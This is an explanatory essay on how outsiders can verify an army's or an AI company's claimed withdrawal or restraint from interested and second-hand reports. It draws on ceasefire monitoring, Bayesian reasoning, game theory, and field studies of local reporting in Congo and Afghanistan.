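# Verifying a powerful actor's withdrawal or restraint through second-hand reports

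## What has to be shown when an actor says it has withdrawn

Armies, governments and companies sometimes announce that they have left a place or stopped an activity, as when an army says it has pulled out of a town or an AI company says it has paused work on a new system. Outsiders can seldom go and check. They depend on residents, local officials, committees, employees and the parties themselves, and much of what they hear has passed through several people. Ceasefire monitors and arms-control inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to the much newer promises of restraint in AI.

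A withdrawal claim is an actor's statement that it has withdrawn. In an invented example, an army has held the hill town of Tolvar for two years with 400 soldiers and twelve howitzers. On 1 March its defence ministry announces that the garrison has withdrawn. A newspaper editor in a neighbouring country has to decide what to print. She cannot get into Tolvar, but she can telephone a baker whose shop faces the main road, a schoolteacher, and the mayor, who owes his post to the army.

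### Presence, departure and no return

The ministry has made three claims: the garrison was in Tolvar, it has left, and it has not returned. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which sent civilian monitors to eastern Ukraine, included claims like the last two in its description of their job. It said that verifying a withdrawal of heavy weapons meant testifying that specific weapons "really have been and remain withdrawn".

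Presence is the easiest to prove. One dated photograph of a howitzer in the school yard proves that the army had artillery in town, but not how much. Anyone checking the departure needs to know the amount. Suppose the baker counts 25 trucks leaving on the morning of 1 March, with about ten soldiers in each and a howitzer behind eight of them. If the garrison had 400 soldiers and twelve guns, about 150 soldiers and four guns are unaccounted for. The same count sounds like a complete withdrawal if the editor has no figure for the garrison.

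She lacks a baseline, an agreed record of what was present before the withdrawal, against which she could measure the change. Arms-control inspectors can create one with a baseline inspection, which records a benchmark inventory or the condition of a facility, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation*. In a war the parties have to supply the baseline, and they may not. The OSCE's *Statement by Ertugrul Apakan, the Chief Monitor* (2015) said the monitors in Ukraine needed the signatories to tell them what heavy weapons they had, where the weapons were, which routes they would take and where they would end up. According to IFSH, a peace-research institute in Hamburg, the mission never received this information. The United Nations' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) lists the same inventory as the first step in a withdrawal,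 and warns mediators that parties are generally reluctant to share it. They are probably reluctant because an enemy could use a list of gun positions to choose targets.

Departure and no return are both claims of absence. "The garrison has gone" means that none of its soldiers or guns remain anywhere in Tolvar, and "it has not come back" extends this to every day since. One sighting can refute either claim. If the schoolteacher's report of meeting an army patrol on 9 March is accurate, the garrison has either stayed or returned. No single report can prove either claim. When the baker says he sees no soldiers, he means he sees none on the main road during shop hours.

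Such a report is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the witness was to notice soldiers if there had been any. Suppose that a platoon slips back into Tolvar on three nights out of thirty. A visitor who picks one night at random has a 90% chance of missing it. With five random nights, the chance of missing every return is still about 57%, and with ten it is about 28%. These figures assume that the platoon does not know the visitor's dates. If it does, it can stay away on those nights.

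Edward Ifft argues in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay for the Arms Control Association, that an international inspectorate may know enough to say that a state is breaking an agreement but should still be careful about certifying that a state is keeping one. Its inspectors may have missed the relevant site, come at the wrong time or interviewed the wrong people. Ifft also recognized that if this caution were taken too far, no compliance question would ever be closed. An inspectorate can, however, investigate a particular allegation and report that it found no evidence for it, which is a much narrower statement than "the garrison has gone" but one that evidence can support.

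### Four ways the claim can mislead

A withdrawal claim can leave the editor with a false picture even when every witness in Tolvar tells her the truth.

The howitzers may have left last autumn, and the ministry may be announcing their departure now to win credit for a concession that requires nothing of it. The baker would then report, correctly, that the town has no guns in it. Nobody could expose this by watching Tolvar after 1 March, because the error is in the baseline, which assumes the howitzers were still there just before that date.

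The garrison might instead move only a short distance, to a quarry four kilometres away behind the ridge, where its howitzers can still hit the town. Whether this is a withdrawal depends on how the parties agreed to define one. The United Nations guidance notes that technical terms in ceasefire agreements have no universally accepted definitions, and that "withdrawal" often refers to a retreat from an offensive posture to a less threatening one. The move to the quarry might meet that standard. In UNIAN's *OSCE reports about 88 militant tanks along Donbas contact line*, Alexander Hug, then deputy head of the OSCE mission in Ukraine, described a similar case in which tanks were parked just beyond the withdrawal lines, battle-ready and within easy reach of the front. An agreement that names a distance and a destination makes it harder to present such a move as a withdrawal.

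Relabelling means keeping the same people or activity in place under another name, uniform or legal form. Suppose the soldiers hand in their uniforms on Friday and report for work on Monday as municipal police. If the editor asks the baker whether he has seen any soldiers, he can truthfully say no, so she would do better to ask whether he recognises any of the police. Drafters can anticipate part of this problem by identifying the groups that a signatory controls or that are aligned with it, as well as the signatory itself, as the United Nations guidance advises.

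Finally, the garrison may leave in front of the cameras on 1 March and come back in April. Only repeat visits can catch this. The OSCE's (2015) daily report, based on information received by 16 September, recorded that monitors returned to the sites where each side kept its withdrawn heavy weapons and found some missing. The monitors could no longer vouch for where those weapons were, though a missing gun might have been in a repair shop rather than back at the front.

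### Monitoring, verification and who saw what

*Enabling Peace*, Kemp's (2026) study of ceasefire technology for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, distinguishes monitoring from verification, two terms people often use interchangeably. Monitoring means broadly observing compliance, by eye or by instrument, and gathering information. Verification is an assessment of whether a party has complied with a specific provision, such as one on moving heavy weapons. PILPG's *Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, a training note, describes monitoring as work for a large force that may include civilians, and verification as work for a small team, normally of military specialists.

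Someone who logs the traffic on Tolvar's main road every day for a month is monitoring. To verify a withdrawal, that person would need a stated term, such as "all twelve howitzers at least 30 kilometres from Tolvar by 1 March", and would have to decide whether the army had met it. Even months of monitoring cannot verify a withdrawal if the term or the baseline is missing. Apakan made this point in his 2015 statement, when he said that his monitors had followed the movement of heavy weapons for five months, but that this was clearly distinct from being able to report the weapons withdrawn.

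Specialists differ somewhat on who judges compliance. Kemp and PILPG treat verification as an assessment a field team can make. Ifft reserves the word for a judgment at the political level, and says inspection teams may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". If a team records no ambiguity, that does not prove the state complied. A government that announces a violation may be relying on intelligence the team never saw, or acting from political motives.

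The word "verification" also leaves open who controls the checking. If the ministry chooses the day and the route and drives a reporter around Tolvar, she has checked only what the ministry let her check. Independent verification is checking by people or instruments whose access and findings the checked party does not control. Between states, it has relied heavily on national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors) and on-site inspection (visits by inspectors to the place itself). *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces their history from the 1940s onwards.

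The editor is working only by telephone, so she needs to know what each person she calls has seen. The baker's count of trucks is a first-hand report, an account by someone who saw or measured the thing reported. When the schoolteacher repeats the baker's statement that the soldiers have left, she is giving a second-hand report. These terms apply to each statement rather than to the speaker, so the baker also gives a second-hand report when he repeats his nephew's claim that the barracks are empty.

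Accounts tend to become less reliable in two ways as people pass them on. People leave out the limits of what was seen, so "25 trucks went past my shop" becomes "they have all gone". Repetition can also look like confirmation. If the teacher, the mayor and the priest all heard the news from the baker, an editor who calls all three still has only one observation.

A first-hand report can still come from an interested party, a source that gains or loses by what its audience believes. The mayor is an interested party even if he walked through the barracks himself. How much his report should change the editor's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

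### What power changes

The army in Tolvar is a party to the dispute that also controls the road into town, so it can turn visitors away or choose the day they come. It can also interfere with instruments. Kemp notes that combatants in Ukraine targeted the OSCE mission's cameras and drones, which he interprets as an attempt to blind the international community. A closed road is hard to interpret, because an army may have a good reason for closing it, such as mines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to an answer from nuclear non-proliferation, which is to presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. An agreement can also make the refusal itself a breach. Under either rule, a closed road counts against the party that closed it.

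The army can also punish witnesses. If the garrison is in the quarry, a baker who says so on the telephone may lose his shop or worse. If it has gone, he has less to fear, though he may worry that it will return. Witnesses therefore have the most to fear when the claim is false, and the editor should expect near silence from Tolvar whether or not the garrison has left. Companies can also punish witnesses, though by milder means than an army. Baker and colleagues cite press reports that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

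Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) quoted his 1961 statement that "detecting violations is not enough". The possible consequences he examined in 1960 included world opinion and the injured country's political reaction and military countermeasures. A strong army facing a weak neighbour may have little to fear from any of these. The editor therefore can't assume that the ministry is honest just because a lie would be easy to expose, unless exposure would also hurt it.

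### The same three parts in promises about AI

Promises of restraint in AI mostly concern general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

- A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and training is the process that builds it from large amounts of data.
- Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In the definition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) they represent the strength of the connections between a network's nodes, and they largely determine what the model does with an input.
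- Inference is running the finished model.
- Compute is the computing work that goes into training or inference, often counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

The difference between training and inference affects how a model's withdrawal can be checked. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost that produces the weights, and inference as a cost that recurs with each use. Once the weights exist, their owner can run any number of copies without training again. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training took. Moving howitzers from a town to a quarry removes them from the town, but a company can withdraw a model from one place and keep a working copy in another.

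A company might promise to pause training, withhold a model, or stay under a compute limit. Each promise can be divided into parts much as the ministry's was.

| Promise | Presence before | Departure | No return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training | A training run was under way or about to start | The run has stopped on every chip the company can use | Nobody has restarted it, there or elsewhere |
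| Withhold a model | A finished model exists that the company could release | Nobody outside the agreed circle can use it | No later release, under this name or another |
| Stay under a compute limit | A count of the chips and of the work already done | No training run exceeds the limit | No later work takes a model past the limit |

An AI company can also mislead in these four ways. It can "pause" a training run that had already finished or that it had never planned. It can move a run to a rented data centre, or keep a model from the public while its own staff use it every day. Baker and colleagues warn that checks on public AI products would not reveal large deployments that are not public. When the company chooses what to call its work, it can easily relabel continued training as "fine-tuning" (further training of an existing model). It can also resume a paused run without telling anyone.

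A company can keep to the wording of a compute limit and still build the capability the limit was meant to prevent. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime sets its obligations by training compute, and none by inference. But a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer when it runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also found no standard method for measuring training compute, and estimated that improvements made after training can be equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more of it. An outsider who confirms that a company stayed under 10^26 FLOP has therefore verified that it kept to the limit, but not that it held back its most capable work.

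A baseline for AI would start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose first locating AI chips, for instance through declarations and physical inspections, and then making sure they stay under watch. For the remaining work, Baker and colleagues say a verifier has to check both that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the company or state says they are and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Ruling out undeclared uses means showing that there are none in any place where enough chips could be running.

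Finding a data centre also helps less than finding the place does in Tolvar. Baker and colleagues note that there is a large leap from locating a data centre to determining how it is used. The baker in Tolvar can recognise a howitzer by sight, but a neighbour of a data centre sees the same building and hears the same fans whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. First-hand reports about a training run therefore have to come mostly from the company's staff and the people it lets in.

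## How much an interested or second-hand report can prove in theory

Many of the editor's sources on Tolvar have a stake in what she prints. She can still learn from them, and she can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The figures below are invented. Where researchers have measured how often local reports are wrong, she can use their figures instead.

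### What one report is worth

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The editor multiplies her odds that the garrison has gone by the report's likelihood ratio to get her new odds. Suppose she starts at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The mayor tells her "they have gone". She estimates that he would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and, because he owes his post to the army, 0.6 if it were false. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 1 and her probability rises to 0.6.

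Suppose the baker tells her the same thing, and she thinks the probability that he would say it if it were false is only 0.1. The ratio is then 9, and her probability rises to 0.9. The two men were equally likely to say this if it were true and differ only in how likely each was to say it if it were false.

An interested source's report can be strong evidence when it hurts his own side. The table compares the mayor with an officer of the rival army, who wants to catch the garrison cheating and seldom admits that it has kept a promise.

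| Statement | Probability if the garrison has gone | Probability if it has not | Editor's belief that it has gone, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor: "they have gone" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mayor: "some are still here" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rival officer: "they have gone" | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| Rival officer: "some are still here" | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.4 |

Each man's report changes her belief substantially only when it goes against what his side would like her to hear. The rival officer concedes a real departure only about a third of the time, but he almost never concedes one that didn't happen, and the ratio of these two rates determines how much his concession should change her belief. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, a study of mediation, notes the same effect in an earlier model by Randall Calvert, where decision makers prefer biased advisers because advice that goes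 against a known bias is highly informative.

The editor has to judge each source's interest correctly. If the rival army is looking for an excuse to move into an "empty" Tolvar, its officer has good reason to say that the garrison has gone, and his statement is no stronger evidence than the mayor's. The result also depends on her initial estimate. If the ministry has lied before and she starts with a probability of 0.2 that the garrison has gone, the mayor's assurance raises it only to 0.27 and the baker's to 0.69.

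### Retelling, repetition and coverage

Suppose each telling has a 10% chance of reversing the story. The baker's account is then right 90% of the time. The schoolteacher's retelling of it is right 82% of the time, which is the 81% chance that neither of them reversed the story plus the 1% chance that both did and the reversals cancelled out. The third telling is right 75.6% of the time, and the tenth about 55%, which is hardly better than a coin toss.

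In practice, retellings probably err more in one direction than the other, because people tend to leave out the limits of what was seen. Suppose that each person who passes on the baker's account changes "some are still here" to "they have gone" 20% of the time, and never does the reverse. After two such retellings, hearing "they have gone" raises the editor's probability of a withdrawal only from 0.5 to 0.69. Hearing "some are still here" lowers it to 0.1, just as if the baker had told her himself. If she knows which way retellings tend to distort a report, she can still give weight to a version that goes the other way.

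Several weak reports can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Five independent sources, each with the mayor's ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 7.6, which raises the editor's probability from 0.5 to 0.88. If all five are repeating one source, her probability should rise only to 0.6, or to 0.69 if they trace back to two. Extra reports from the same origin still help a little, because five people who agree on what the baker said make it more likely that he said it, but they don't make the baker any more reliable.

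Witnesses are also independent only if, given the facts, a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. Separate witnesses can fail this test. Five residents who each watched only the main road will all miss a platoon that comes and goes by the quarry track, and residents who fear the same colonel may all give the same false answer even if they have never spoken to one another.

Even perfectly honest and accurate witnesses can report only on the places they have seen. Suppose the army held 20 sites around Tolvar and has kept troops at three of them. A visitor who picks five sites at random will miss all three with probability (15 × 14 × 13)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 40%. Ten visits bring this down to about 11%, and it takes twelve to get below 5%. Five clean visits therefore favor full withdrawal over three occupied sites by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which raises the editor's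 probability of withdrawal from 0.5 to 0.71. If the alternative is a single occupied site, they raise it only to 0.57. If the army chooses the five sites, it can leave out the occupied ones, and five clean visits are then no evidence against either possibility. The branch of game theory on inspection games studies how to choose sites when the other side is trying to guess the choice.

### What interested parties will reveal

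So far the editor has had to guess that the mayor would lie with probability 0.6. Game theorists try to derive such figures from what the speaker wants. They start with cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without any direct loss and that affect the outcome only if they change what the listener does.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modelled a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then acts in a way that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth.

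To see why, suppose the ministry gives an exact figure. The number of soldiers left in Tolvar is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400, and the ministry wants the editor to print a figure 40 below the truth. If she believed exact figures, it would say 160 when there were 200. She would expect this and add 40 to whatever it told her, so it would subtract 80 instead. Whatever she added, the ministry would subtract 40 more than that, so she could not rely on any exact figure.

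A vaguer statement can. Suppose the ministry says only "few" or "many", meaning fewer or more than 280 soldiers. If it says "few", the editor prints 140, the middle of the range from 0 to 280. If it says "many", she prints 340. With exactly 280 soldiers in town, the ministry would want her to print 240, which is equally far from both. With fewer than 280 it does better by saying "few", and with more by saying "many", so it has no reason to lie. If the ministry wanted the figure only 10 too low, it could use up to four suitably chosen categories and still have no reason to lie. If it wanted the figure at least 100 too low, not even two categories would work, and she would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, talk is in this sense more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in their proof that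 such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

A ministry that wants the world to believe in a complete withdrawal, whatever the facts, would announce one whether or not it had happened. Its announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the editor no reason to change her estimate. At the other extreme is a speaker who doesn't care what the listener does. Kydd gives the example of a stranger who asks the time. Nobody has a reason to mislead her, so telling the truth is an equilibrium. A baker with no stake and nothing to fear would be in the same position, though such a baker may be hard to find in a garrison town.

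All this assumes that the editor can't check anything she hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with another large body of theory, in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but can't lie. The best-known question in that theory is whether rival interested parties will together reveal the whole truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that the answer depends heavily on the listener.

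A good enough listener may not need a rival. Suppose the army can prove that any empty site is empty, and it shows the editor 17 of the 20. She knows it would have been glad to show her the other three if they were empty, so she concludes that they are occupied. The army therefore can't gain by holding back an empty site. This works only if the editor thinks strategically and knows both what there was to show and what the army wants her to believe. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed listener, though it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

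I think most of these conditions fail together when one party controls the road. Without a baseline, the editor doesn't know there are 20 sites, so 17 empty ones look like a complete withdrawal. If there may be mines at the other three, she can't tell whether the army is silent about them because of the mines or because it has something to hide. The rival army's interests are directly opposed, but its officers can't get in to collect proof, so they can only add more unverifiable claims. What the army does show her may also prove less than it seems to, since a tour of an empty barracks proves only that it was empty during the tour.

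One way round this is to ask for evidence that is easy for an honest party to produce and hard for a dishonest one. Sanchirico builds a model of legal regulation on this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*. The fine depends on evidence that is easier or harder to produce according to how the party has behaved. In Tolvar, the editor might ask the army to let a reporter walk through any building she picks that afternoon. An army that has left gives up very little by agreeing, while one with 400 men in town would have to move them within hours.

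### Waiting for complaints

Visiting sites is expensive, so the editor might prefer to publish a telephone number and wait for calls. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes between these two approaches in the United States Congress's oversight of agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) summarize it, Congress examines the agencies itself through documents, hearings and field observations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies on its behalf. This is attractive because the people an agency harms will often notice first, and they bear much of the cost of watching.

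When residents are afraid to complain, a fire alarm's silence is weak evidence of withdrawal, but a complaint can still be strong evidence against it. Suppose the probability that residents complain within a month is 0.7 if soldiers are still in Tolvar and 0.1 if they aren't, since some people will mistake a police van for a troop carrier. A month without complaints then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, in favour of withdrawal, and raises the editor's probability that the soldiers have left from 0.5 to 0.75. If fear cuts both complaint probabilities to a tenth of what they were, silence raises her probability only to about 0.52. A complaint still has a ratio of 7 to 1 against withdrawal and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.125.

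Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, argues that the victims of a broken treaty make good monitors when they can readily detect both the effect of the breach and who is responsible for it. Whether their own government takes up their complaint depends on whether it wants to protect them. Combining the victims' ability to monitor with their government's interest in protecting them gives four arrangements.

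| | Victims can easily detect a breach | Victims can't easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Their government protects them | Victims and states monitor, as in trade agreements | The treaty organization monitors, as with nuclear non-proliferation |
| Their government doesn't | Victims and NGOs monitor, as with human rights | NGOs do most of the monitoring, as in many environmental treaties |

A withdrawal from Tolvar falls under more than one column. Soldiers who stop people at a checkpoint are easy to detect and blame. A howitzer in the quarry affects no one until it fires, and Dai lists armament among the breaches whose effects are latent. If the soldiers have become municipal policemen, residents can feel the effect but may be unable to show who is behind it. The row depends on whose army it is. A foreign garrison's victims may have a government eager to pass on their complaints, while people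 complaining about their own state's army would need an NGO.

Dai's nuclear case shows how poorly fire alarms can work when a breach has latent effects. Other states usually don't feel the effects of a country's breach unless it tests a weapon, and insiders who might want to disclose the breach face strict secrecy. South Africa kept twenty years of nuclear activity largely hidden from the public. States responded to this sort of problem by giving the International Atomic Energy Agency the money and authority to run patrols.

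Victims of human rights abuses know what happened, but Dai points out that speaking out may bring them more abuse, while the benefit is spread across everybody. NGOs can take on some of that risk. In Nigeria, two lawyers founded the Civil Liberties Organization in 1987, and its staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons before the lawyers published a report. The visits matter to the editor because an NGO that only passed on what prisoners told it would add another step between the prisoners and the editor. Dai also warns that NGOs tend to pick their targets and often seem to want political influence more than an exact account of who is complying, which makes some of them interested parties.

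Her theory explains who does the monitoring but doesn't show how accurate the monitors are, and she chose her cases for breadth. In *Information and International Agreements*, Raustiala (2010) later assembled a dataset of nearly 200 treaties to test conjectures about how agreements organize information, but these also concern treaty design.

### Listening without exposing the witness

Acting on a complaint can deter people from making another. If ceasefire monitors visit the quarry only when the baker has telephoned, the army can infer from a visit that he called. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this problem with an authority, a potential wrongdoer and a witness whom the wrongdoer can threaten. In a 2013 draft, Chassang and Padró i Miquel used the term "silent corruption" for the bad outcome, in which the authority responds so faithfully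 to reports that the wrongdoer can deter people from making them.

Their remedy is to weaken the link between report and response. Suppose the army thinks there is an even chance that the baker has called the monitors, and the monitors visit the quarry 80% of the time after a call and never otherwise. A visit then proves that he called. If they also visit 40% of the time when nobody has called, a visit raises the probability that he called only from 0.5 to 0.67. The monitors waste some trips to give the baker this cover. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest getting people to complain first, and then scaling up enforcement while keeping constant how much each intervention reveals about whether someone complained. They also show that an authority can use unverifiable reports alone to put bounds on its estimate of how much wrongdoing there is, even when witnesses have different reasons to lie.

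Pooling complaints from many witnesses to protect them can backfire. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), a preliminary paper, models offenders who can commit several offences and witnesses who risk retaliation. If a court adds up the accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence, and the punishment is severe, the witnesses' reports can become almost uninformative. One reason is that the offender's choices make the witnesses' knowledge negatively correlated, so when one witness has something to report, another tends to have less. The editor's calculation with five independent reports assumed that nobody was arranging what each witness would see.

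### Believing a go-between

The editor may hear about Tolvar from a diplomat who has been talking to both governments. Kydd argues that for one important kind of message, neutrality is not a reason to trust the diplomat more, though many people would treat it as one.

He compares two attempts at mediation. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. This was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. Haig admitted that his sympathies were with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Victor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milosevic. Russia was generally seen as Serbia's friend. The Russians told Milosevic that he should take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he then accepted NATO's proposals.

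In Kydd's model, one side (the listener) has to decide how much to concede to an opponent who may or may not be willing to fight. A mediator has imperfect information about whether the opponent will fight. In Kydd's numerical example, a signal that the opponent is weak should raise the listener's belief in that weakness from 0.5 to 0.6, the same increase that the mayor's word justified. But if the mediator passes that signal on, the listener will concede less and the risk of war will go up. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore say that the opponent is ready to fight no matter what he has learned, so the listener has no reason to believe him. A mediator who also wants the listener to keep more of what is in dispute will admit that the opponent is weak when he thinks so, which makes him credible when he says that the opponent is strong. This bias helps only up to a point, because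 a mediator who is more hawkish than the listener would hide the opponent's strength.

Kydd's evidence is suggestive at best. He cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that challengers did worse when the mediator was their ally, as the theory predicts. But he concedes that many of those mediators were great powers that may have used threats and rewards as well as information. He also notes the counterargument that, in the Serbian case, Russia's preferences no longer matched Milosevic's and the invasion threat wasn't important.

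The model is about willingness to fight, but the same incentive applies to a report of withdrawal. An envoy whose only aim is to keep a ceasefire alive has a reason to say that the garrison has left Tolvar whether or not it has. An envoy allied to the side that wants the garrison gone would normally raise the alarm if he found soldiers there, so the editor can give more weight to his word that they have left. Either envoy also needs information of his own. Kydd points out that a party with a reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff a mediator whom the opponent trusts. Even a scrupulous envoy adds nothing to the ministry's announcement if he knows only what the ministry told him.

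Bias doesn't help with every task. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) considered mediators who try to persuade two parties to trust each other in a single round of dealings. He found that mediators are ineffective if they favour one side or want only cooperation. They have to care about the issue and hold a moderate position on it. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that credibility can also come from a free press, which makes deception riskier for mediators from democracies because it is more likely to be uncovered. The editor could therefore ask what the diplomat would lose if a photograph next week showed the garrison still in place.

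## Measured accuracy of reports from local people

Researchers have measured some of the quantities the editor has so far had to guess. Most of their work comes from eastern Congo and Afghanistan and concerns reports of attacks and armed groups.

A collection of reports can contain three kinds of error. A report is missing if a platoon is still in Tolvar's school and nobody tells the editor. A report is false if the priest says the platoon is there after it has left. A report is a duplicate if the baker and the teacher each mention the same platoon and the editor counts two. An army that falsely claims to have withdrawn benefits most from missing reports, because they make an occupied town look empty. Missing reports are also hard to measure, because researchers can find them only by comparing the collection with another record of events.

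### Village reporters in eastern Congo

Van der Windt and Humphreys (2016), in *Crowdseeding in Eastern Congo*, tested crowdseeding, in which researchers choose villages and reporters, give the reporters phones, and collect their reports by text message. Crowdsourcing lets anyone send a report, but a crowdsourcing platform launched in Congo in 2008 received only a handful of messages before it fell out of use.

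The Voix des Kivus reporting system started in August 2009 in four villages in South Kivu province, chosen to include both violent and peaceful places. A year later, the project began adding 14 more villages, drawn at random within strata. Each village had three reporters: the chief, the head of the women's association (either could appoint someone else) and a person the villagers elected. The 54 reporters received at least two days' training and a sheet of numbered codes, such as 12 for the presence of government soldiers. They also got $1.50 of phone credit a week and a refund for each message, so reporting was free but earned them no extra money. Some had to walk up to three hours to charge a phone until the project gave each village a $25 solar charger.

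The reporters sent 4,783 messages with some content, covering 5,081 events. In the first year a field coordinator visited each reporter at least once a fortnight to check whether the events had happened and whether any had gone unreported. He found no false reports of incursions, assaults or killings, but he found numerous events that one or all of a village's reporters had failed to send. The lack of such false reports is encouraging, but the visits took place while the project was still mostly confined to four villages, and a dozen people who expect a visitor to check their work may be more careful than callers to a newspaper.

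The overlap between reporters gives a rough idea of how many events went unreported. At the start, only about 30% of the reported events came from two or more of a village's three reporters. If every reporter had the same chance of reporting any given event, independently of the others, each would have reported about 28% of events, and about 38% would have gone unreported. The true unreported share could be lower, because some reporters said they divided the work and didn't report events they knew a colleague had already sent. It could also be higher if all three tended to miss the same events.

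A survey of village chiefs recorded nearly twice as many events on average as the text messages did, which also suggested that many reports were missing. But the survey covered only three of the project's villages and took place after the weekly payments had stopped. In one of these villages, the text messages recorded far more army visits than the survey did. The correlation between the two methods' village totals was low with that village's figure included and 95% without it. Even the higher correlation doesn't show that either method was accurate, because the chiefs who answered the survey also took part in the messaging.

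Duplicates were easier to deal with. The project's software merged identical messages if one reporter sent them within half an hour, or if different reporters in the same village sent them within 24 hours. This left 4,623 distinct events, so about 9% of the event reports were repeats. The rule could wrongly merge two separate lootings on the same day, or count one looting twice if two reporters chose different codes for it. The researchers needed second reports to check the first, so they told the early reporters to send every event whether or not a colleague had done so, and the overlap rose.

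Although they lived near soldiers, the reporters in South Kivu wrote almost weekly that government soldiers had seized people to carry loads or build shelters, and none told the project that they felt a need to censor themselves. They could mark how widely the project should share a message. Of the 1,468 messages that carried such a mark, 1,092 were for everybody and 176 were for the project alone. The project left village names out of its public bulletins and sent the versions that included them to only a few approved organizations.

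These results may not carry over to a larger system. Van der Windt and Humphreys warned that a project like theirs becomes truly useful only at scale, when armed groups are also most likely to take an interest in who is reporting. They did not test this because the reporters, not the researchers, would have borne the risk.

### News reports compared with other records

Most outsiders hear about a place like Tolvar from the news, so it matters how news reports compare with what residents say. Van der Windt and Humphreys compared messages from village reporters, up to the end of 2010, with ACLED, a dataset of conflict events that draws mainly on the media. In the category where the two matched most closely, attacks on civilians, ACLED had 11 events for the whole area and the village reporters had 103. The villagers attributed 46% of attacks to the government army, while ACLED attributed two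 of its 11 to the army and six to rebels. An editor who relied on ACLED would have thought the area much quieter than the villagers did, and would have blamed rebels for most of the attacks it recorded. There is no authoritative record to settle which source is closer to the truth.

In Afghanistan, researchers had something closer to an authoritative record, the incident database that American and allied forces kept for their own use. *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) compared it with news reports, using 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009 that appeared in both sources. According to Weidmann's summary for Good Authority, the two sources agreed on the number of casualties in about half of the cases, and the media did not tend to exaggerate or understate it. Only about half of the news-based locations were within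 15 kilometres of the military's GPS location.

An error of that size would make news reports useless for some questions about withdrawal. Tolvar's garrison might have moved to a quarry four kilometres away, and a report that can be 15 kilometres out can't show whether the garrison is in the quarry or the town. Weidmann found something similar in an earlier reanalysis, where the apparent agreement between media and military records on Afghanistan disappeared once he compared them over smaller areas.

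The location errors were larger where fewer people lived, and larger for shootings than for roadside bombs. Weidmann's explanation is that more people can safely look at the site of a bomb after it has gone off, so reporters have more witnesses. His comparison includes only events found in both sources, so it can't show how many attacks the media missed or whether they reported any that never happened.

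*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) examines which attacks go unreported. Weidmann compared international news reports with a military dataset that included almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Attacks in places with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear in the news. The difference was large enough to mislead researchers. In the news data, phone coverage seemed to go with more insurgent violence, but Weidmann found no such effect in the military data. An army that wants Tolvar to look quiet could therefore keep some violence there out of the news by switching off the phone mast.

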